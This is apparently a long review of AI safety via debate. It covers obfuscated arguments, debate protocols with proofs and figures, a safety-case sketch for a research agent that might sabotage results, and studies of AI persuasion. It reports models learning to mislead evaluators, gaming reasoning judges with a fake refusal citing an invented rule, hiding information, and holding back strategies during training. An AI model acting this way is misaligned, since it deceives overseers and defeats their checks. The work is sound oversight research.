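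An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater defends a long chain of reasoning by saying a mistake is too unlikely to worry about, and the other says there must be one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost certainly correct in an obfuscated one. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, they had about 30 statements in each before they were halfway through. By the time the debaters reached a small step, they often barely disagreed about it. The largest gap was between near certainty and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. And a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only 74% sure that all are right, if mistakes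 in different steps are independent.

### What it costs to find the flaw

Suppose a debater supports each disputed claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true, and the debate goes six levels deep. At each level the critic picks one subclaim to dispute. The debater has to state only 24 subclaims, but the full argument would end in 4⁶ = 4,096 final steps. If one of those steps is wrong and the critic has no idea which, the debate has a 1 in 4,096 chance of ending at the flaw.

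The table shows the debate model's results with the uphold rate u at 0.9 and the false-alarm rate s at 0.1, the same values as for the able judge. True claims survive 90% of the time at every depth.

| Levels | Subclaims spoken | Final steps implied | Find rate f | False claim survives | Gap f(u − s), in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25% | 70% | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 6.25% | 85% | 5 |
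| 3 | 12 | 64 | 1.6% | 88.75% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 0.4% | 89.7% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 24 | 4,096 | 0.024% | 89.98% | 0.02 |

For each extra level, the dishonest debater has to write only four short statements, and the find rate falls to a quarter of what it was. The critic would have to search four times as many steps to make up for this. At six levels, the false side needs only 1.0002 times as much effort as the true side to gain each further point of survival by answering invented objections, so single crossing barely holds.

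A harsher penalty for losing can hardly help at this depth. The penalty deters false claims without also deterring true ones only if it is between about 8.98 and 9 times the reward for winning. To set it in that range, the designer would have to know the survival rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Real critics may do better than guessing. A critic that picks the branch with the flaw 60% of the time at each level reaches the flaw in 4.7% of debates, about as often as the weak critic in the earlier examples. For false claims to lose on average, the critic must find more than half of all flaws, which requires picking the right branch at least 89% of the time. A critic can therefore understand the subject fairly well and still lose when the argument has many levels.

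The judge also can't avoid the problem by choosing more cleverly which steps to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a limit that holds even if the judge can see the whole argument and an honest critic helps. For an argument of this shape, where every step has to hold, a judge who makes 100 checks will accept the true version and some false one with probabilities that differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, the judge needs about 3,277 checks, which is most of the argument. The proof assumes that the final steps are all different and that the only way to learn a human's judgment on a step is to ask.

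The result would be very different if the conclusion could still hold with a few steps wrong. If it failed only when at least a tenth of the 4,096 steps were wrong, a random descent into a false argument would reach an error about one time in ten, and a few dozen debates would almost certainly expose it. The protocols researchers have since designed to remove the problem use this difference.

### Can the judge tell which arguments are obfuscated?

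Barnes and Christiano argued that honest arguments about hard questions, like obfuscated ones, are often long and depend on every step. A judge who rejected all such arguments would reject true claims along with false ones on the questions where debate is most needed.

The judge could also accept objections in which the critic says that there is a mistake but cannot say where. An honest critic could then object to every obfuscated argument, but a dishonest critic could use the same words against every long honest argument. The judge would accept invented objections as often as real ones, so false claims would be no harder to defend than true ones.

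A more promising idea is to ask whether the critic would have found a mistake if one existed. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater could explain that mathematicians can check the proof of the primality test fairly easily, while nobody can search for the factors efficiently. The critic's failure to find a mistake is then evidence for the honest argument but little evidence for the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano accepted this and said they did not expect the RSA-2048 example itself to cause trouble in a real debate.

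They thought that the physics arguments would be harder to expose. An experienced physicist may sense that a problem should be simpler to solve using energy than using forces, and may distrust an argument that uses forces. This sense comes from having solved many problems, and the physicist may be unable to justify it to someone who hasn't. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge usually knows as little about the subject being debated. Even experts can overestimate how strongly a failure to find mistakes supports an argument, since mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

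Honest debaters often have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning that led them to their answer. They may have reached the answer through shortcuts that the judge wouldn't accept, so they have to construct a longer argument without them. Such a difference therefore isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty either.

Cross-examination doesn't help either. It exposes a debater who keeps changing what a statement means, but the statements in an obfuscated argument can have clear meanings. A saved copy of the dishonest debater will answer consistently, because it can't find the flaw any more than the critic can.

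*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests testing whether the debater can answer questions of the kind its argument relies on. In the RSA-2048 debate, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the debater whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. If the copy confidently answers no when the critic knows the answer is yes, the critic has shown that the copy claims knowledge it lacks. The test works only if the critic can make up questions whose answers it knows and the copy can't tell them from real ones. The post gives an example, based on a cryptographic hash function, in which no one can efficiently make up such a question together with its answer. The copy can also answer that it doesn't know. This would count against it only if the judge had reason to think the made-up question was about as hard as the real one, and according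 to the post's discussion, nobody had found a useful way to make that idea precise.

Comments on the same post give some grounds for optimism. One reader pointed out that an obfuscated argument must spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be difficult in many other subjects. It may also be hard to tell an elaborate lie that doesn't soon contradict itself. Someone replied that milder cases are probably common, such as when a debater offers the best plan it has found but suspects that more work would turn up a better one. In such cases, giving the critic more time may be enough. RSA-2048 is unusually hard because partial progress towards a factor reveals almost nothing.

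### What debaters with limited resources can support

The debaters could write out their complete arguments before the debate and quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, because the honest debater can then look for an unsupported step in a finished text. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out and check. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. In MA, Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins to decide what to check. MA is close to NP but allows a small chance of error, so debate loses most of the extra reach suggested by the PSPACE and NEXP results.

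Debate could still be useful within this limit. An AI system can check an argument that would take a person many lifetimes to read, so the judge may be able to trust conclusions that no unaided human could verify. But the argument must either be small compared with the computation available for training the system or be robust enough that only many mistakes could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

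Part of the reason is that experts can often be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check step by step. AI systems may have the same difficulty with what they have learned from data. A system defending a rule of thumb that has worked well on millions of examples could state how well the rule did on each half of them and let the critic challenge one half, as in the prime-counting game. But neither debater is likely to have stored the results for every subset, so neither could identify which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano thought this kind of knowledge needed a different method, and began to look for one.

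### How strong the evidence is

Obfuscated arguments are mathematically possible, but the evidence on how common they are comes from a small group of people debating physics puzzles. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that a dishonest debater could use the tactic in general. They had written a number of these arguments and judged, from reading them over, that someone who practised would become good at it. When a reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. In the pipe debate, the person who could not find the mistake had also made the argument, and a second physicist might have found it in minutes.

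The group did not measure how often obfuscation won debates that the honest side would otherwise have won. They found its benefit to the dishonest side less clear in free-form debates, because that side could already use evasion and ambiguity. Obfuscation stood out only after the new rules made those tactics harder to use.

Later papers express more confidence that obfuscation is a problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and is likely to appear in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main known way for debate to give a different result from the full argument, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among the problems that remain after cross-examination. All three cite the 2020 work, so they don't add independent evidence that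 the problem is common. A 2023 study of debates between people did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem.

Results with human debaters may also understate the danger. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report wrote that AI systems might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it. An AI system in training could try thousands of ways to split up a false claim and keep those its opponent failed to refute, without ever learning where the flaws were.

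## Debate protocols proved to keep honest play affordable

Obfuscation works because the dishonest debater can leave most of an argument unwritten, while the critic has to say where the flaw is. Researchers have designed one protocol that makes the debater write out the whole argument. Another lets the critic express a little doubt about every step and makes the debater show where that doubt is misplaced.

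### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) examines what debate can settle when the honest debater has realistic limits on its computing power and the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have to work efficiently. The paper treats human judgment as a black box. The debaters can predict what a person would say about a step, but the judge can find out only by asking someone. Some famous theorems about how a single prover can convince a weak checker are false when a computation includes such a black box, but competition between two provers avoids this problem.

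Alice answers a question by writing out all T steps of the work, some of which call for human judgment. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier ones it directly depends on, consults a person if the step calls for human judgment, and declares a winner. If Alice made a mistake, Bob can find it by redoing the work. The honest side's computation grows as T log T, so going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the work per step. The number of human judgments the judge needs does not grow with T.

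If people always give the same answer to the same question, a true claim with an honest defender always survives and a false one with an honest critic never does. In the three-rate model, f and u are then both 1 and s is 0. No amount of computation can save the false claim, which is a stronger result than single crossing requires, since single crossing only needs false claims to take more computation to defend than true ones.

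People often disagree, though, so the paper adds a protocol for judgments that vary. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to decide which studies to leave out, and for one of them she puts the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods at ¾. The two debaters then generate a random draw together, so that neither can fix it, and the

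draw decides whether the study is left out. If Bob thinks the ¾ is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾. True claims survive at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%, however much computation the dishonest side uses. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the 60% to about 98%.

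The guarantee holds only if small errors in the judgments have a limited effect on the result. The paper calls this limit K. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. An average of many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

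The number of human judgments grows with K² and not with T, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a K of 1 requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and a practical protocol would need far fewer of them.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. This may be reasonable for a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, since the debaters go through the whole text and a person reads only a few sentences. For a large change to a piece of software, Alice must document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the only human-checkable argument is too long to write out, the protocol cannot be used. Barnes and Christiano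 had already accepted this limit in 2020, and doubly-efficient debate makes honest play feasible by staying within it.

### How few places the judge has to look

A judge's time is expensive too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. They proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the count grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (Formally, the class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each question length.)

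Alice again writes out a computation, and Bob points to an error. The computation can be written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. With a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

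No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits, or at least about 17 if the judge can choose at random where to look. For a question of this length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 43 queries if checking the debate takes a circuit whose size is the square of the question's length. Their statement that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem, is right about the growth rate but optimistic about the number.

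These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a judge may need about 3,277 checks for an argument with 4,096 steps, because the two proofs make different assumptions about what the critic knows. In the earlier proof, nobody could learn a person's judgment on a step without asking. Here both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong. The paper lists as open problems whether the number of queries stays small when the debaters have limited computing power, and how it changes when the judge also has to ask people about their values.

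A judge's limited reading time doesn't necessarily make debate fail. If a critic can find the flaw, the judge may need to read only a few dozen bits to confirm it.

### Making the prover locate the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol that lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten and changes who has to find the error. The debate is a zero-sum game between Alice, the prover, who gives an answer and defends it, and Bob, the estimator, who replaces the critic and only states probabilities.

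1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Together these figures imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
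4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the last two steps.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the final subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer, and whether she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one of the four is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he no longer has to pick one to attack. His probabilities, zero for the main claim and 75% for each subclaim, are consistent.

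Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities. If she picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying the figure is too high does no better. If she hides the flaw six levels down among 4,096 final steps, Bob assigns a probability of 4,095/4,096 to the step she reaches, and her expected gain is still zero. An honest prover can expect a positive reward, so a flaw that nobody can locate no longer helps the side that put it there.

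Code review is similar. A reviewer given one enormous function may be unable to find any bugs in it but can still say it probably has some. The programmer must then supply tests. If the programmer doesn't know where the bugs are either, none of the reviewer's doubts will stand out as unreasonable.

### Stability, and the correction of 2026

Bob could abuse this freedom by spreading small doubts across the subclaims of an honest argument. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are all within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. A smaller ρ means that errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion less.

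The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, overturning 50 of those would leave 150 on each side and no majority. Bob could claim that some 50 of the 200 are wrong, without saying which. He would doubt each favourable study by only 50/200, or 25%, but the conclusion by 100%. This is the most efficient way to spread his doubt, so ρ is 100/25, or 4.

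ρ depends on the size of the majority, not on the number of studies. If 90% of the studies were favourable, ρ would be 2.25, and if only 51% were, it would be 51. By contrast, an argument that needed all 300 studies to be right would have a ρ of 300, because a 1-in-300 doubt about each study could add up to certainty that one was wrong.

This definition, new in the July 2026 version, corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others). The new definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken alone). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now coauthors of the paper, found and fixed the error.

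The marginal version is demanding because Bob can choose how his doubts are correlated. Suppose he gives each of the 200 favourable studies a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that 50 or more were wrong. But he can instead claim an 80% chance that some group of 50 are wrong together and a 20% chance that none are. He still gives each study a 20% chance of being wrong, but he now doubts the conclusion by 80%. The protocol passes only the marginal probability of the chosen subclaim to the next round, so an honest argument has to withstand doubts correlated in this way.

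### What an honest prover earns

The completeness half of the theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim before a person judges. If ρ is 4 and the debaters split the claim three times, this lower bound is 1/256.

To see where the figure comes from, suppose that Alice's answer is true and Bob gives it a probability of only 20%, an error of 0.8. Stability limits this error to 4 times his largest error on a subclaim, so after the first split he can stay consistent only if he is off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim. Alice, who knows the right answers, picks the subclaim where he is furthest off. The rewards quadruple at each stage.

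| Stage | Weight of the reward | Smallest error that keeps Bob consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/256 | 0.8 |
| First split | 1/64 | 0.2 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| Human judgment | 1 | A person's answer exposes the error |

Bob saves 0.8/256, or about 0.003, by denying Alice part of her opening reward. At the end, the person's answer exposes an error of 0.0125 at full weight, so he loses four times what he saved. Returning to the truth earlier does not help him, because Alice collects 0.8/64, which is also 0.0125, whether he does so at the first split or a later one. His best strategy is to be honest from the start and let Alice have her 1/256.

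Soundness, the other half of the theorem, concerns a prover who is sometimes wrong. Whatever strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward at or below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an allowance that Bob can shrink by doing more work. If Alice is right on 80% of questions, her average reward is at most 0.8/256 + η, which is less than an honest prover's 1/256 if η is small enough. Soundness does not depend on stability, so Bob can hold Alice to the bound however fragile or obscure her arguments are.

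Together, the two halves imply that training should produce correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an estimator who has adapted to her strategy.

### What the estimator has to compute

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot tell in which direction they are off, so he does not need to know which subclaims are true. The proof starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever a test Alice could run would distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to defeat that test. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction limits the number of adjustments and therefore the size of the finished strategy.

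Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but training has to find it. The strategy also uses Alice's own abilities at every stage, so the result applies well to two copies of one model and much less to a strong prover facing a weak estimator.

The size of the strategy grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five, and more than a billion for nine. Alice would therefore have to group 300 drug studies into a few broader claims instead of listing each one as a subclaim, and the grouped argument might be less stable than the original.

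The work also grows with 1/η². To guarantee correct answers on at least 95% of questions, with ρ at 4, three splits and five subclaims in each, the theorem requires η to be 0.01/256. The bound is then about 10¹⁵ operations for every bit of the question, before including a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The argument would have at most 125 final steps, which a person could read. The bound is a worst case, and a trained estimator might need far fewer operations, but at this scale the theorem doesn't show that debate takes less work than reading the argument.

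Each additional split multiplies the size of the full argument by q and the bound on Bob's work by roughly ρ², so the theorem guarantees an advantage that grows with depth only if ρ is below the square root of q. For example, each claim can rest on three true subclaims, any two of which would be enough. Then ρ is 1.5, and each level multiplies the bound on Bob's work by 2.25 and the size of the full argument by 3. Such arguments need spare evidence at every level. The forum post that introduced the protocol said that enough independent pieces of evidence can always supply it, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann. The post left open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell that three pieces are independent.

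The 95% guarantee also requires that, on all but about one question in 25,600, the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. The proof needs these exceptions to be this rare because a prover can lose far more on one bad question than the 1/256 it earns on a good one. Training might succeed under looser conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Who pays for fragile arguments

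In ordinary debate, the burden of obfuscation fell on the critic. Prover-estimator debate shifts it back to the side defending the false claim. Splitting an argument into more subclaims no longer raises the prover's reward unless the prover knows something about where the flaw is, and in that case the estimator can use the same knowledge.

But honest provers also earn less if their arguments are fragile. In a protocol with one split and rewards set for a ρ of 4, an honest prover with a stable argument would earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If Alice is honest but her claim rests on 30 steps, all of which must hold, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 1/30 chance of being the wrong one. He gives the main claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets no opening reward. She can earn only 1/30, or 0.033, for showing that he was wrong about the step she picks. According to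 the soundness bound, a prover who was right on only 53% of questions could earn as much.

The designers could instead set the rewards for a ρ of 30, since an argument with q subclaims in each split never has a ρ above q. The guarantee would then cover honest provers with such arguments, but it would be only 1/900 after one split and 1/27,000 after two. That signal is about as weak as in a debate where the critic guesses at random, so the designers have to choose how much fragility to accept.

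In signaling terms, the protocol separates true claims from false ones when the truth has a stable argument. Otherwise the two pool, as they did with obfuscated arguments, except that both now fail where both used to pass. A judge who would rather have no answer than a wrong one will prefer this, but it helps little if the most important questions have only fragile arguments. Mathematical proofs are obviously fragile, since one false step can ruin them, and the paper suggests having debaters write them in a language that a computer can check. Other cases are harder to recognise. Someone in the forum discussion gave the example of whether the world's largest person is a man. The answer depends on whether a random man is more than 50% likely to be larger than a random woman, so when that probability is near 50%, a tiny error in estimating it reverses the answer.

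### How far the theorem should change minds

In the same discussion, one of the researchers who first described obfuscated arguments praised the formal work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into parts. The original worry was about distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Anyone could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In this researcher's view, the new protocol did not solve the 2020 examples.

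This objection seems right about true claims with fragile arguments, and the paper acknowledges that its protocol rejects them. The theorem still adds to a policy of ignoring suspicious arguments. It gives a rule for scoring them that doesn't require the judge to recognise which are suspicious, and it states how stable an honest argument must be to earn a given reward. It doesn't establish how many important questions have arguments that stable. The objector saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscation may turn out to be rare in practice, or someone may design a protocol that accepts long, fragile arguments when the debaters can quickly tell which branch contains a mistake.

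Another commenter asked what happens if the human judge is predictably biased, for instance by always finding gloomy claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the human's answers contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that debate is a fast way to get the result of a much larger process in which people judge every branch. If people are systematically wrong, that larger process may be unsafe, and a perfect debate would reproduce its mistakes. He thought some protocols might withstand some kinds of systematic error, but called this a big issue that needed more work. In the three-rate model, prover-estimator debate addresses a low f, while a biased judge lowers u or raises s.

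### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator. They used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, so the prover received at most 20 updates.

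Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's outputs were close to 50% at every level.

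Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, and that ordinary training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. The worry is reasonable, because the theorem describes what happens at equilibrium, not how to reach it. But their experiment is weak evidence for it. They write in the abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely moved from its starting point, so there was hardly any optimization pressure to exploit anything. The estimator was trained only to be accurate, whereas in the protocol it loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they built no test with deliberately hidden flaws.

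The results show that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. A prover that cannot split a claim into relevant parts cannot make a stable argument, and an estimator that always outputs 50% gives the prover little to respond to. Guan and Hou propose checking that the judge's answers are consistent, collecting a set of coherent subclaims, and training the estimator only on those before training the prover and estimator against each other again. An experiment like this with much stronger models would be a fairer test.

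### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and send back something like a research paper. Developers would then reset the data centre.

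The developer would have to defend four claims: that training came close to the equilibrium of the debate game, that a system at that equilibrium makes few mistakes, that continued training keeps the error rate low once the system is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot do serious harm. The theorem about prover-estimator debate addresses the second claim, but it has to be combined with evidence that the human judgments at the bottom of the debates, or a model's predictions of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

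No choice of rewards removes one difficulty with the first claim. A system might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. If both debaters did this, they could settle into a stable pattern that looked like an equilibrium but wasn't one. To test for this, the sketch suggests freezing the prover and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that the prover was not holding anything back. The sketch calls for methods of this kind to guarantee that a system has explored its options, but says that nobody yet knows how to make such a guarantee robust. In the sketch's assessment, nobody could make a strong safety case along these lines in 2025.

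The sketch also covers only uses where a few mistakes do little damage, because the theorem limits only the average error over many questions. Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can choose which true things they say, and they could use this to hide information in the subclaims.

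## Persuasive falsehoods when no equal opponent answers

All of these protocols depend on an opponent who answers. To see how much the opponent adds, we need to know how easily a system can make a false claim persuasive when nobody answers it, or when the opponent is weaker than the system.

Discussions of persuasive AI often conflate the finding that AI systems can persuade people and other AI systems of false claims with the finding that this takes no more effort than persuading them of true ones. Only the second finding contradicts single crossing. If an hour's work persuades 40% of listeners of a false claim, single crossing can still hold as long as the same hour persuades 70% of them of a true one. A test therefore has to put equal effort into arguing for true and false claims, which most studies of persuasive AI don't do.

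### Training against an evaluator

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval and then checked whether the answers people approved were right. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from another model that imitated human ratings, either of such arguments or of chatbot replies in general. A separate model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a story answer and ten to judge a program.

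| Task | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Implied change in approval of right answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | About −10 |
| Stories, ratings of chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | About +2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | About 0 |

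Correctness barely changed, yet evaluators approved many more wrong answers. In one example, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The last column is calculated from the others. Evaluators err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so subtracting the error rate from the approval rate cancels out the wrong answers and leaves the right ones. This calculation assumes that the models got about half the story questions right throughout. The training raised approval of wrong answers by 18 to 24 points but apparently barely changed approval of right ones, and in one case seems to have lowered it.

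*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, gives another explanation for this apparent evidence that wrong answers gain approval more easily. The code for the story questions cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but could hardly make the answers more accurate. When the researchers gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the two story set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

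The rise in wrongly approved answers still stands, because Wen and colleagues measured it with people. For the stories, though, the rise shows what a system learns when it cannot find the truth and would not be rewarded for finding it, so it can't show which kind of answer is easier to defend. The programming result is less exposed to this criticism. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training.

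A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that reason at length before giving a score from 0 to 9. They used a large model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to score highly with the smaller judges. When the judges scored without reasoning, the models ended up with top scores from the judges, but their scores from the large model fell. When the judges reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too.

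The scores rose because the models had found a trick that worked on both judges. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on changing one's habits, for example, one model refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, added a marker suggesting its response had ended, and then praised its own refusal. Using this trick, a model with eight billion parameters beat a standard competitor about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

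The study scored the general quality of responses, so it does not compare true answers with false ones. It is more informative about when deceiving a judge takes computation. Training took about five days on 64 processors, but once a model had learned to deceive the judge, a worthless answer took about as little computation as a good one. Training is therefore a fixed cost, like the membership fee in Vaccari's model, and it protects the judge only until somebody has trained such a model.

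### Persuading people

Trials with people usually measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

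A developer who selects for persuasiveness can therefore expect to lose some accuracy. But this trade-off concerns the accuracy of the statements inside an argument, not whether its conclusion is true. The experiments did not compare arguments for true and false conclusions at equal effort, and accuracy may have fallen only because the models made more claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

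The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from saying more. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters did after further coaching. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

The contest here was between AI and people, and many of the policy positions were neither true nor false. Still, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). If an invented fact persuades as well as a real one and takes no longer to write, persuading people with falsehoods takes no more effort than persuading them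 with facts. But the researchers did not assign accurate and inaccurate claims at random, so some other difference between the conversations could explain the pattern.

### True and false claims at equal effort

Two experiments come closer to a direct test, because they had the same persuader argue for both true and false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI system to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for one usually meant defending a falsehood.

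The first test used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 points in favour of promoting the theory to about 1 point in favour of debunking it. With ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9, again with no significant difference. If each further step of persuasion took more effort for a falsehood, the same effort should have moved people less far towards the conspiracy theories than away from them, but on average it didn't.

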